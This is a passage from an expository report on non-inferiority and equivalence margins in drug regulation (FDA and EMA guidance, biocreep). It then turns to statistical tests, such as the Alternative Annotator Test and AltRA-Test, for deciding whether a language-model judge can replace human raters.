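The FDA splits the choice of margin into two steps. M1 is the whole effect the established drug has over placebo, as far as earlier trials can show. A new drug that is worse by less than M1 still does some good. M2 is the largest part of that effect that regulators are willing to lose. It can't exceed M1 and is usually smaller, because a drug that kept only a small part of a life-saving effect would harm patients who could have had the established one.

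Researchers estimate M1 by pooling the earlier placebo-controlled trials and taking the end of the 95% confidence interval closest to no effect, in case the average was too favourable. M2 comes from clinical judgment.

Regulators followed both steps for reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. The established drug was streptokinase, whose benefit had been hard to see because so many trials were non-significant. The pooled trials showed that streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and M1 was set at the cautious end of the interval, 2.1 points. The FDA decided that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

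The European Medicines Agency gives an invented example with rounder numbers. An established drug beats placebo by 13 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16. The largest possible margin is therefore 10 points, the lower end of the interval. If the margin is 4 points, a new drug that passes keeps at least (10 − 4) / 10 = 60% of the established drug's effect, provided that this effect really is at least 10 points in the new trial.

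Many trials measure effects as ratios. Warfarin, a blood thinner, prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, and six trials published between 1989 and 1993 compared it with a placebo. Patients on warfarin had 0.361 times the rate of strokes and related clots, with an interval from 0.248 to 0.527. Taking the cautious end, going without warfarin multiplies the risk by 1 / 0.527 = 1.898, and that is M1. The FDA again wanted to keep half the effect. Halving a ratio on the logarithmic scale means taking its square root, so M2 was 1.378. (Simply halving the 90% increase in risk would have given a more lenient margin of 1.45.)

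In the trial, patients who took the new drug, ximelagatran, had 1.39 times the event rate of patients on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The difference was not statistically significant, because the interval includes 1. But 2.12 is above M2 and even above M1, so the trial had not ruled out that ximelagatran was no better than a placebo.

### Where the "half" comes from

M2 is often half of M1 in trials of heart drugs. The FDA admits that this is partly for practical reasons, since a trial that had to show a drug keeps 60% or more of the effect would often be too large to run. Requiring a drug to keep 75% of the effect instead of 50% halves the margin, which roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

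Antibiotics usually have much larger effects, so the FDA commonly accepts a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points for them. For pneumonia caught outside hospital, there are no placebo-controlled trials from which to calculate M1, so the FDA relied on records from the 1920s to the 1960s. In those records, between 31% and 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of patients on antibiotics. The records are old and the patients were not randomised, but the gap in death rates is so wide that a margin of about 10 points is safe even if the estimates are quite inaccurate.

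Sometimes no margin is defensible. Six trials tested whether aspirin prevents deaths after a heart attack. Five favoured aspirin, but in the largest one slightly more patients died on aspirin than on placebo (10.9% against 9.7%). The pooled risk ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. That interval includes 1, which means no effect, so M1 is zero, and showing that a new drug matches aspirin can't prove that it saves lives. Leaving out the largest trial would have produced a margin, but the FDA considers that invalid without a good clinical or scientific reason.

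### Fixed margin or synthesis

The procedure described so far is the fixed-margin method, also called the 95–95 method because it uses one 95% interval for the old trials and another for the new one. The synthesis method instead combines all the data in a single calculation. Researchers still decide in advance what fraction of the established drug's effect the new drug must keep, but they don't convert it into a margin.

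The two methods differ only in how they combine the uncertainty. If $SE_N$ is the standard error from the new trial and $SE_H$ the standard error from the historical trials, the fixed-margin method is equivalent to using $SE_N + SE_H$, while the synthesis method uses

$$\sqrt{SE_N^2 + SE_H^2}$$

This is the correct formula for two independent errors. It always gives a smaller number than the fixed-margin method, which in effect allows for unfavorable chance errors in both sets of trials at once.

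In the European example, the new drug scores 5 points better than the established one, with a standard error of 3.06, and the historical standard error is 1.53. In the last row of the table, the observed advantage is 1.5 points instead of 5.

| | Fixed margin | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Combined standard error | 4.59 | 3.42 |
| Estimated advantage over placebo | 18 | 18 |
| 95% interval for that advantage | 9.0 to 27.0 | 11.3 to 24.7 |
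| Keeps at least 60% of the effect? | Yes | Yes |
| Same question, observed advantage of 1.5 | No | Yes |

The FDA wants the stricter fixed-margin method for M1, because a drug that fails the M1 test may have no effect at all, but it accepts the synthesis method for M2. The European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry (EFSPI) called this confusing in *Comments on Draft FDA “Guidance for Industry”*, its response to the 2010 draft. EFSPI asked why the synthesis method would not be valid for M1 if it is valid for M2.

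The FDA argues that the larger standard error leaves some room for the established drug to work slightly less well than it used to. This precaution is reasonable but imprecise. The European Medicines Agency notes that the extra room may not be enough, because it depends on the new trial's precision, which is unknown during planning. It prefers to set aside a fraction of the effect explicitly.

### When neither drug works

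When a trial finds two drugs similar, the result "can mean either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective", as a US regulation has stated since 1985. The company therefore has to explain why the drugs should count as effective in that particular study.

The company has to establish assay sensitivity, the ability of the trial to reveal a difference of a given size if one exists. In a non-inferiority trial, this means that the established drug would have beaten a placebo by at least M1 if the trial had included a placebo group. Nobody can check this directly without a placebo group.

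For some conditions the assumption is unsafe. Even well-run trials of effective drugs for depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain often fail to find any advantage over placebo. If two antidepressants do equally well in a trial without a placebo group, a placebo might have done equally well too. The European Medicines Agency advises against non-inferiority trials without a placebo group in these areas. The ideal is a trial with three groups (new drug, established drug and placebo), which is easier to justify when going without treatment for a while does no lasting harm. If a placebo group isn't possible, the trial may have to show that the new drug is better than the established one.

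### When the old effect has changed

Using old trials to set a margin also requires the constancy assumption, which is that the established drug has the same effect in the new trial as in the old ones. The table shows what happens in the European example if this assumption fails, with the margin still at 4 and the new drug worse than the established one by exactly that amount.

| Established drug's true effect in the new trial | New drug's effect over placebo | Share kept |
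|---|---|---|
| 13 | 9 | 69% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | −2 | None, and worse than placebo |

A margin well below M1 gives some protection, because the established drug could lose more than half its effect before a useless drug fell within the margin.

The effect can shrink in many ways. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Other treatments improve, so the drug adds less benefit. The patients may also differ. *Some essential considerations in the design and conduct of non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, Odem-Davis and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with pneumonia. Antibiotics greatly reduce deaths among elderly patients and those with bacteria in the blood. If researchers set the margin using data from those patients but run the new trial in young people who were unlikely to die anyway, a completely ineffective antibiotic could pass. Fleming and colleagues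 say companies were widely doing something similar.

The old estimate may also have been too high from the start. Researchers tend to choose the established drug with the most impressive past results, and some of those results were impressive by luck.

Constancy also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a drug reliably prevents a quarter of treatment failures. Where 80% of patients on placebo fail, it lowers the rate to 60%, a gain of 20 points. Where only 20% fail, it lowers the rate to 15%, a gain of 5 points. Only the ratio of the two rates stays constant. A 20-point margin based on older trials in the first setting would let a new drug have a failure rate of nearly 35% in the second, far worse than the 20% on placebo. A ratio margin of 1.33 would limit the new drug's failure rate to 20%. The FDA switched to ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs because death rates after heart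 attacks were falling even without the drugs.

After the trial, the European Medicines Agency expects companies to compare the established drug's results, the mix of patients and the amount of missing data with those in the earlier trials. If the established drug performed differently in the new trial, the margin may no longer be appropriate, even though the company fixed it in advance.

### Why sloppy trials pass

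Suppose the established drug cures 80% of patients, the new one cures 65%, and the margin is 10 points, so the new drug should fail. If a quarter of the patients in each group take the other group's drug, the cure rates will be about 76% and 69%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 7.5, and the new drug will pass if the trial is large enough.

Mistakes in recording the outcome have the same effect. If assessors record a random 20% of outcomes incorrectly in each group, the measured gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, which is also inside the margin.

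The same mistakes would also shrink the gap in a superiority trial, which tries to show that one treatment is better than another. But there a smaller gap makes the trial more likely to fail, so the company's carelessness hurts its own chances. *Through the looking glass* gives an extreme case, in which a botched randomisation leaves each group with half its patients on each drug. A superiority trial would then probably find no difference, while a non-inferiority trial would very likely succeed.

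Some carelessness makes a pass harder, as the mistaken labels in the example grader's equivalence test did by widening the confidence interval. Errors that pull the two groups' results together are the dangerous ones, because a larger sample then makes a wrong pass more likely.

Some researchers try to solve the problem with a per-protocol analysis, which includes only patients who followed the plan. *Through the looking glass* and Fleming and colleagues reject this as the main analysis, because randomisation makes the two groups comparable and dropping patients afterwards can undo that. Older European advice required a drug to pass both with and without the patients who departed from the plan. Under the new European draft, companies should generally include all randomised patients and avoid per-protocol analysis as a default. The only real remedy is to run the trial better, since the size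 of the bias is usually unknown afterwards.

### Non-inferior and significantly worse

A new drug can pass a non-inferiority trial even when the trial shows it is significantly worse than the old drug. *Through the looking glass* describes a trial with a margin of 3 points, in which the 95% interval for the new drug's result minus the old drug's runs from −2.7 to −1.5. The new drug is non-inferior because the whole interval is above −3, but it is also significantly worse because the whole interval is below zero. The FDA includes the same case among its illustrations of possible results.

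EFSPI objected to the FDA's approach because, in such cases, the same data would count as a success if the company had planned a non-inferiority trial and as evidence of inferiority if it had planned a superiority trial. However, the two conclusions are compatible, just as the example grader could be both significantly different from people and equivalent to them. The problem is the word "non-inferior", which most readers will take to mean "not worse". "Not unacceptably worse" would be accurate, and it would prompt readers to ask who decided what was acceptable.

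### The dispute over M2

EFSPI objected mainly to M2 itself. A drug tested against placebo only has to beat placebo, so EFSPI questioned why a drug tested against an established treatment should also have to keep half of that treatment's effect. It called this an "arbitrarily higher standard" and the choice of fraction "subjective", arguing that companies with different advisers would arrive at different values of M2. It also asked whether the acceptable loss would have to be zero when the outcome is death. EFSPI wanted the FDA to require only M1.

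Fleming and colleagues, two of whom worked at the FDA, use pneumonia to defend the higher standard. In one group of patients over 50, about 50% died without specific treatment and 16% died on early antibiotics. A new drug with a third of that benefit would beat placebo, but about 39% of patients would die on it, 23 more per 100 than on early antibiotics. The FDA also cites a 1995 policy statement by President Clinton and Vice President Gore, under which new treatments for life-threatening or seriously contagious diseases must be as effective as existing ones.

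In a more careful version of its argument, EFSPI said that the need to preserve an effective treatment's effect should not depend on which kind of trial a company runs. This is right in principle, but in practice that need mostly arises where companies run non-inferiority trials. They run these trials because withholding the established treatment would do serious harm, which is also why a new drug should not be allowed to lose most of that treatment's benefit.

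The FDA kept M2 in the final guidance. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the agency did not give the new definition companies had wanted. But the FDA treats M2 less strictly than M1. For example, it may accept a trial that shows a drug keeps 48% of the effect when the trial was supposed to show 50%.

Regulators can be much more flexible than that. Two trials compared the cancer drug Xeloda with a standard drug combination, and each was meant to show that Xeloda kept at least half of the combination's survival benefit. One trial ruled out a loss of more than 39% of that benefit, but the other could only rule out a loss of more than 90%. The FDA relaxed the requirement, partly because there were two trials and partly because Xeloda shrank more tumours and closely resembled one of the drugs in the combination. The extra evidence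 was relevant, but EFSPI could fairly cite this case as an example of a subjective standard.

M2 is subjective in that no calculation can produce it. But dropping it would set the acceptable loss at nearly the whole effect, which is also a judgment, and a much worse one for patients with a fatal disease.

### The European draft

The European Medicines Agency's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter about where the judgment should come from. The agency took comments on the draft from 13 November 2025 to 31 May 2026. In August 2026 it still listed the document as a draft, so the two older guidelines it is meant to replace, from 2000 and 2005, presumably still applied.

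The draft separates two claims that a company might make. Absolute efficacy means that the new drug is better than placebo. Relative efficacy means that it is not worse than the established drug by more than a clinically acceptable amount. Keeping a fraction of the established drug's effect helps to support a claim of absolute efficacy, because it protects against a failure of the constancy assumption, but it does not justify a claim of relative efficacy. *Through the looking glass* gives the example of a childhood vaccine that prevents 96% of cases. A new oral vaccine that kept half of this effect would prevent 48%, and few parents would want it, even to spare their child an injection.

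For relative efficacy, a company has to explain what the loss of efficacy would mean for patients. The agency suggests consulting specialists and patients' representatives, and looking at earlier trials in the same disease where experts judged a difference of a certain size to be irrelevant. The margin should normally be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would consider important. For side effects, where there may be no benefit to preserve, the margin should depend on how much extra risk is acceptable. The company has to specify all margins in the protocol before the trial.

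The draft conflicts with American practice on two points. The FDA lets the feasible size of a trial influence M2, whereas the European agency rejects margins chosen because a trial can achieve them. Fleming and colleagues write that companies often choose margins that are much too large because these allow smaller trials and make success more likely.

The FDA and the European agency also disagree about drugs with compensating advantages. The FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug with, say, fewer side effects. The European agency does not accept assumed advantages as a reason for a wider margin when a company plans its trial. The company should first demonstrate the advantages, and regulators can then weigh them against the loss of efficacy. The European position seems better, at least for advantages that the trial still has to confirm, because a drug could otherwise benefit from the wider margin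 and then turn out not to have the advantage.

### Biocreep

A margin limits how much effectiveness can be lost in one comparison. If each new drug becomes the comparator for the next, small losses can add up. Statisticians call this biocreep.

Suppose 50% of patients recover without treatment and 70% recover on drug A. Regulators set the margin at 10 points, half of A's 20-point effect, and use it from then on. Each new drug is 5 points worse than the one before.

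| Trial | True recovery rates | Loss in this trial | Share of A's effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 65% and 70% | 5 points | 75% |
| C against B | 60% and 65% | 5 points | 50% |
| D against C | 55% and 60% | 5 points | 25% |
| E against D | 50% and 55% | 5 points | None |

Drug E is no better than no treatment, yet the conclusion of every trial in the chain was correct, because each loss was smaller than 10 points. With 1,600 patients in each group, the new drug has a better than 80% chance of passing each trial, and all four pass nearly half the time. A team that validates each new automated judge only against the previous one runs a similar risk.

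Real chains are seldom this bad. New drugs are sometimes better than their predecessors, and *Through the looking glass* considers the full slide to placebo unlikely in most cases. But a non-inferiority trial measures a new drug only against its comparator, not against the drugs that came before, so preventing the slide depends on the choice of comparator and margin.

Recalculating the margin at each step would help. Half of B's 15-point effect is 7.5 points, and with that margin C would fail about two times in three. But nobody has measured B's effect against placebo. A better safeguard is to follow the FDA's advice and use a comparator whose effect is well defined, preferably by placebo-controlled trials. In this example, that drug is A. Drug C is exactly 10 points worse than A, so it would pass a direct comparison at most 2.5% of the time, and D and E would almost never pass.

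Going back to A as the comparator works only while A is still effective. If bacteria have become resistant to A, E could match it without helping patients. Researchers then need a different kind of trial. For example, they can add either the new drug or a placebo to the standard treatment, or run a placebo-controlled trial in patients who can't take the standard treatment.

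## Tests built to decide whether a language model can replace a human rater

A judge is interchangeable with a human rater if it differs from the other raters no more than another person would. Researchers have built three tests for this, all for tasks where the only standard available is the labels of several people. Calderon and two colleagues proposed the Alternative Annotator Test. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equivalence test called a Statistical Turing Test. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for data in which different people label different items. Calderon and both colleagues also worked on AltRA-Test.

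| | Alternative Annotator Test | Statistical Turing Test | AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Non-inferiority | Equivalence | Non-inferiority |
| Margin | 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the type of rater | A fraction of the gap between two groups of people | 10% of the disagreement among people |
| Raters | At least 3, who label many of the same items | At least 4, in two groups that label the same items | At least 3 labels per item, from anyone |
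| Recommended items | 50 to 100 | At least 80 | At least 100 |

### Leaving out one rater at a time

Suppose three raters and a judge label the same 100 responses. The Alternative Annotator Test leaves out one rater, A, and compares A's labels and the judge's labels with those of the other two. For each response, the test credits whichever of A and the judge matches more of the other two raters or, for numerical scores, has the smaller error. If they tie, both get credit.

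Let $\rho_{J}$ be the share of responses on which the judge does at least as well as A, and $\rho_{A}$ the share on which A does at least as well as the judge. The hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \rho_{J} \le \rho_{A} - \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \rho_{J} > \rho_{A} - \varepsilon$$

This is a non-inferiority test with a margin of $\varepsilon$. Ties cancel out, so a margin of 0.2 means that the share of responses on which the rater does strictly better may exceed the judge's share by up to 20 percentage points.

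A paired t-test gives a p-value for A. The researchers repeat the procedure for B and C and correct the three p-values for multiple testing. Unlike TOST, this test needs the correction because a judge can pass without winning against every rater. The winning rate is the share of raters for whom the test rejects $H_0$, and the judge passes if it is at least 0.5, which with three raters means winning against at least two. Calderon and colleagues suggest that high-stakes uses could require a higher winning rate.

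"Winning" can mislead in the same way as "non-inferior", because a judge can win against a rater who did better. Suppose A does better than the judge on 15 of the 100 responses, the judge does better on 10, and they tie on 75. The gap is 5 points in A's favour, with a standard error of 5 points. If the results for B and C are the same, each p-value must be below about 0.027 after the correction.

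| Type of rater | Recommended margin | p-value for each rater | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.20 | 0.002 | Pass |
| Skilled annotators, such as students | 0.15 | 0.024 | Pass |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.16 | Fail |

The labels are identical in all three rows. Only the description of the people who produced them has changed.

Calderon and colleagues give two reasons for allowing a larger margin for experts than for crowd workers. Replacing an expert saves more money and effort, so a team should be willing to accept a larger loss in exchange. Experts also usually agree with one another more than crowd workers do, and a pass against unreliable raters means less, so the margin should be smaller when the raters are unreliable.

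At margins above 0.3, nearly every model in the study passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly every model failed. The test therefore best separates good models from bad ones between those values, but these results don't establish how large a loss is acceptable.

The cost argument works badly for safety. Teams tend to hire experts where mistakes are most serious, so the rule of thumb allows the widest margin for judges whose errors could do the most damage. Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the things a researcher might consider, and they accept any margin with a reasonable justification. But their three recommended values depend only on the type of rater, and a busy team will probably use them unchanged.

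### Results, and a judge that never flags anything

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, the models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations tested. All six passed when estimating star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed when comparing two chatbot conversations. A model could also pass on one part of a task and fail on another. For images of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

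The test's measure for comparing judges ranked a small Mistral model as the best judge on a dataset of ratings for machine-written summaries, although the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. This happened because people gave the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time, and the model's scores were similarly lopsided.

Safety data are often lopsided too. Suppose 5 of 100 responses are unsafe, all three raters agree on which ones, and a judge calls everything safe. Each rater does better than the judge on 5 responses and ties on 95. The gap is 5 points with a standard error of 2.2 points, so the judge wins against all three raters even at the strictest recommended margin of 0.10. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. Anyone who applies the test to a safety grader needs this adjustment or a sample with many more unsafe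 responses.

### An equivalence test for agreement within a group

He and colleagues start with a group of people and calculate its Krippendorff's alpha. They then replace one person with the judge, recalculate alpha, put the person back, and repeat this for everyone in the group. If the judge behaves like another member of the group, the average alpha of these mixed groups ($\alpha_{mixed}$) should be close to the original ($\alpha_{human}$). The hypotheses are

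$$H_0:\ |\alpha_{mixed} - \alpha_{human}| \ge \delta \qquad\qquad H_1:\ |\alpha_{mixed} - \alpha_{human}| < \delta$$

To estimate how much alpha varies by chance, they use a bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the labelled items, with replacement, and recalculating alpha each time. They then apply TOST to the results.

The margin comes from a second group of people who labelled the same items. If $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are the alphas of the two human groups, the margin is

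$$\delta = (\alpha_a - \alpha_b) \times \text{fraction}$$

where the researcher chooses the fraction, for example 0.5 or 0.8. The idea is that people already tolerate a difference of this size between one group of raters and another, so a judge that changes alpha by less should be acceptable.

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 100 items from each of two datasets. In MovieLens, people rate films from 1 to 5. In PolitiFact, crowd workers rate the truth of politicians' statements on a three-level scale. The researchers also replaced people with random labels as a control. Each p-value in the table is the larger of the two from TOST, since both tests have to reject.

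| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. He and colleagues conclude that models can imitate people's taste in films more easily than their judgment of facts. That may be true, but the PolitiFact figures are poor evidence for it. The model changed alpha by only 0.002, far less than the average margin, and probably failed because the margin was so unstable. The margin's standard deviation over ten repetitions was 0.030, almost as large as its average, so the margin was probably close to zero in some repetitions.

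The random labels work like a placebo group in a drug trial, because they show whether the study could have detected a useless judge. The MovieLens study could have detected one. On PolitiFact, random labels reduced alpha by only 0.008 and came closer to passing than the model did, so that study lacked assay sensitivity and even a pass would have meant little. This is probably because the people barely agreed with one another, which left little agreement for a bad judge to reduce, and because the effect of replacing one person shrinks in proportion to the size of the group, which here was 43.

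The margin is also very noisy because it comes from a single comparison between two groups of people. If the groups happen to have the same alpha, the margin is zero and no judge can pass, but the margin is wide when they differ a lot, perhaps because one group was careless.

The p-value calculation is doubtful too. It treats each bootstrap sample as a new observation, so drawing more samples lowers the standard error without adding any labels. On MovieLens, the p-values did tend to fall as He and colleagues drew more bootstrap samples.

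Like any equivalence test, this one can also fail a judge that outperforms the human raters by too much. That suits a study of how opinions vary among people, but not a team that only wants reliable labels.

### AltRA-Test

Both earlier tests need the same people to label many of the same items. Crowd workers often label only a few items each, and many published datasets don't record who gave which label. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 did not meet the earlier tests' requirements.

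AltRA-Test avoids the problem by ignoring who the raters are. It works as follows:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the items.
2. For each item, pick three human labels at random.
3. Make a second version of this panel in which the judge's label replaces one of the three.
4. Calculate alpha for the human panels ($\alpha_h$) and for the mixed panels ($\alpha_m$), and work out the margin.
5. Repeat a few hundred times. The judge passes if $\alpha_m$ plus the margin is greater than $\alpha_h$ in at least 95% of the repetitions.

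The hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \alpha_m \le \alpha_h - \varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1:\ \alpha_m > \alpha_h - \varepsilon$$

and for panels of $k$ labels the margin is

$$\varepsilon = c \cdot \frac{3}{k}\,(1-\alpha_h)$$

with a recommended $c$ of 0.1. The factor $3/k$ makes the margin smaller for larger panels, where replacing one label has less effect. For panels of three, the margin is simply a tenth of $1-\alpha_h$, the human disagreement. It is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 when human alpha is 0.6, and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 when human alpha is 0.3.

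Such differences in alpha are easier to picture as disagreement rates. In a mixed panel of three, two of the three pairs include the judge. Suppose the judge uses each label as often as people do. If it disagrees with people 15% more often than they disagree with one another, the panel's disagreement rises by 10%. The table applies this to safety verdicts where both the judge and people call 20% of responses unsafe.

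| Human alpha | Margin | Two people disagree on | Judge and a person may disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.2% of responses | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 12.8% | 14.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 22.4% | 25.8% |

The limit of 1.15 applies to the same ratio that was suggested for judges based on individual bioequivalence. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* had a ratio of 1.2, so it would slightly exceed the limit.

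Omar and colleagues chose $c$ by simulation. They generated items with known correct labels, then added random errors to the labels of simulated people and a simulated judge. With 200 items and $c$ at 0.1, a judge that made fewer errors than people passed 98% of the time, and a judge that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. The rate at which worse judges passed reached 5% when $c$ was about 0.135. With 100 items, better judges passed 88% of the time. Labels with only two options, such as safe and unsafe, were the hardest case, and only 82% of the better judges passed with 200 items. A team testing a safety grader should therefore plan for more than the recommended minimum of 100 items.

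On real data, they tested 18 models, each on the datasets it could process, for a total of 201 judge-dataset pairs. When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 pairs (35%). In 49 of these, replacing a person with the judge raised agreement. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, as in the earlier study, and none passed on the severity of hate speech or the persuasiveness of arguments.

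When Omar and colleagues counted a pair as a pass if any of up to five prompting methods passed, the total rose to 95, or 47%. This figure overestimates how often replacement is justified, because each judge had several attempts on the same items. A team that wants to try several prompts can choose one using part of its labelled data and run the test on the rest.

One dataset allowed the test to be checked against correct answers. It contains small photographs of objects and animals, which people identify with 94% accuracy on average. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, 9 were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when people are nearly always right, but much weaker evidence that it works for tasks like judging harm, where people agree far less often.

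### Noisier people make an easier test

The margin in AltRA-Test grows as people disagree more. Omar and colleagues argue that people naturally agree less on subjective tasks, so the agreement of a mixed panel should have more room to vary. A proportional margin allows a judge to increase disagreement by the same percentage on each task, whereas a fixed margin of 0.05 would allow a 50% increase when human alpha is 0.9 but only about 7% when it is 0.3.

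This is a reasonable way to decide whether to hire one more person from the same pool. If the available people are unreliable, a judge that is slightly worse than they are may not be much of a loss. But it is a poor way to decide whether the judge's verdicts are good enough to rely on, because the formula widens the margin whether people disagree because the task is subjective, the instructions were unclear or the raters were tired. With a fixed margin, an equivalence test stops careless labelling from helping a judge, as the example grader showed. AltRA-Test partly removes that protection, because careless raters are easier to match and also widen the margin. Scaled limits for highly variable drugs were justified on the grounds that patients already tolerated the variation, and AltRA-Test lacks that justification.

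The effect is extreme when people hardly agree. Omar and colleagues simulated a judge that assigned labels at random. It never passed the test when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05. They therefore recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below that level and account for 39 of the 201 pairs.

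For the Alternative Annotator Test, Calderon and colleagues advise the opposite, a smaller margin when people agree less. Both rules have a rationale, but the earlier advice seems better for safety. Low agreement makes it less clear what the labels mean, and a wider margin adds to that uncertainty.

Alpha also treats misses and false alarms alike, and requiring a minimum alpha of 0.2 does not fix this. Suppose 20% of responses are unsafe, and each person misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, independently of the others. Human alpha is then about 0.56, so the margin is 0.044. A judge that misses 40% of unsafe responses but never raises a false alarm lowers the panel's alpha by only 0.023. With enough labelled responses, this judge will almost certainly pass, even though it misses twice as many unsafe responses as a person.

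None of the three tests can detect errors that the judge shares with the people it is compared with.

### Equivalence and separate groups

Omar and colleagues offer two variants for studies in which differences of opinion matter. One of them, the equivalence variant, requires $|\alpha_m - \alpha_h| < \varepsilon$, so a judge also fails if it makes the labels too consistent. This variant needs a different constant (they use 0.125) and many more items. In their simulations, a judge exactly as noisy as people passed 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

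The group-wise variant runs the ordinary test separately on the labels from each group of people, and the researcher can require a pass in every group. Separate tests matter because a majority can outvote a minority in a mixed pool. In simulations with one large and one small group, a judge that labelled like the small group rarely passed, even if it made fewer errors than people.

Omar and colleagues applied this variant to DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations. They sorted the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four of the 11 judges, each with its best prompt, passed the test against the whole pool of raters. Of these, only Google's Gemma 3 12B also passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups.

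The paper describes this as a misalignment with one group, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. All the failures were narrow, and failing a non-inferiority test shows only that the data did not rule out an unacceptable loss. A judge that has to pass 13 tests will also fail some by chance. The result is a good reason to collect more labels for that group before relying on these judges.

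DICES-350 is also the only one of the 20 datasets on which Omar and colleagues could run all three tests.

| Test | Judges that passed on DICES-350 |
|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test, margin of 0.10 | 9 of 11 |
| AltRA-Test | 4 of 11 |
| Statistical Turing Test, fraction of 0.5 | 2 of 11 |

Which test passes more judges depends on the dataset. On a dataset about irony, 9 judges passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. Across the nine datasets where both tests could be run, they gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. A paper that reports only that its judge "passed a statistical test for replacing human raters" therefore omits an important detail by not naming the test.

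### Thresholds from essay scoring

Long before large language models, testing companies had to decide whether software could score essays alongside human markers or instead of them. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out criteria for evaluating such software from the Educational Testing Service, an American company that runs large examinations.

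| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the software and a human marker | Weighted kappa of at least 0.70 |
| Loss compared with the agreement between two human markers | At most 0.10 |
| Difference between the software's average score and the human average | At most 0.15 standard deviations |

The weighted kappa here counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. The threshold is 0.70 because the software's scores then account for about half of the variation in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). It isn't based on what happens to students who get the wrong score.

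The thresholds work better together than alone. If two human markers agree at 0.85, the software has to reach 0.75. If they agree at only 0.60, the second threshold would let the software fall to 0.50, but the first still requires 0.70. Poor human agreement therefore can't lower the standard below 0.70, whereas AltRA-Test has no such floor. The third threshold catches software that ranks essays correctly but marks them too generously or too harshly. Williamson and colleagues set a stricter limit of 0.10 on the difference between software and human marks within groups of test-takers, which serves a similar purpose to group-wise testing.

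The essay criteria are weaker in one respect because they apply to the observed figures rather than to the end of a confidence interval, so software can meet them by luck in a small sample. A team testing a judge could keep the fixed floor and the limit on loss but require the whole interval to satisfy both.

### Margins in recent papers

Singh's audit of compressed models found that few papers on language models state a margin. Those that do seldom use it to compare an automated judge with human raters.

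*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that adjust the sound of a recording in response to requests such as "make it warmer". Eleven listeners rated both models on 30 requests, using a five-point scale. The smaller model scored 0.115 points higher on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.095). Because this did not prove the models equivalent, Stylianou and colleagues ran an equivalence test (TOST) with a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference was 0.002 to 0.229, which is within the margin, so the test counted the models as equivalent.

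The researchers justify the 0.25 margin with a common rule of thumb that treats half a standard deviation as the smallest difference of practical importance. Half a standard deviation of these ratings is 0.44 points, so 0.25 is stricter. But the spread of the ratings doesn't show how large a difference listeners would care about. The result would have failed at a margin of 0.20, so it matters a lot whether the researchers fixed the margin before they saw the ratings.

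The table compares this margin with the one that Xu and colleagues used for rewritten answers and the two in AltRA-Test.

| Comparison | Margin | Reason given | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and rewritten answers, rated by students | 0.30 points on a five-point scale | Less than a tenth of the scale | Convention |
| Two models that adjust sound, rated by listeners | 0.25 points on a five-point scale | Stricter than half a standard deviation | Convention |
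| Judge and typical rater, AltRA-Test | 10% of human disagreement | In simulations, most better judges pass and fewer than 5% of worse ones do | Simulation |
| Judge and typical rater, equivalence variant | 12.5% of human disagreement | In simulations, fewer than 5% of clearly different judges pass | Simulation |

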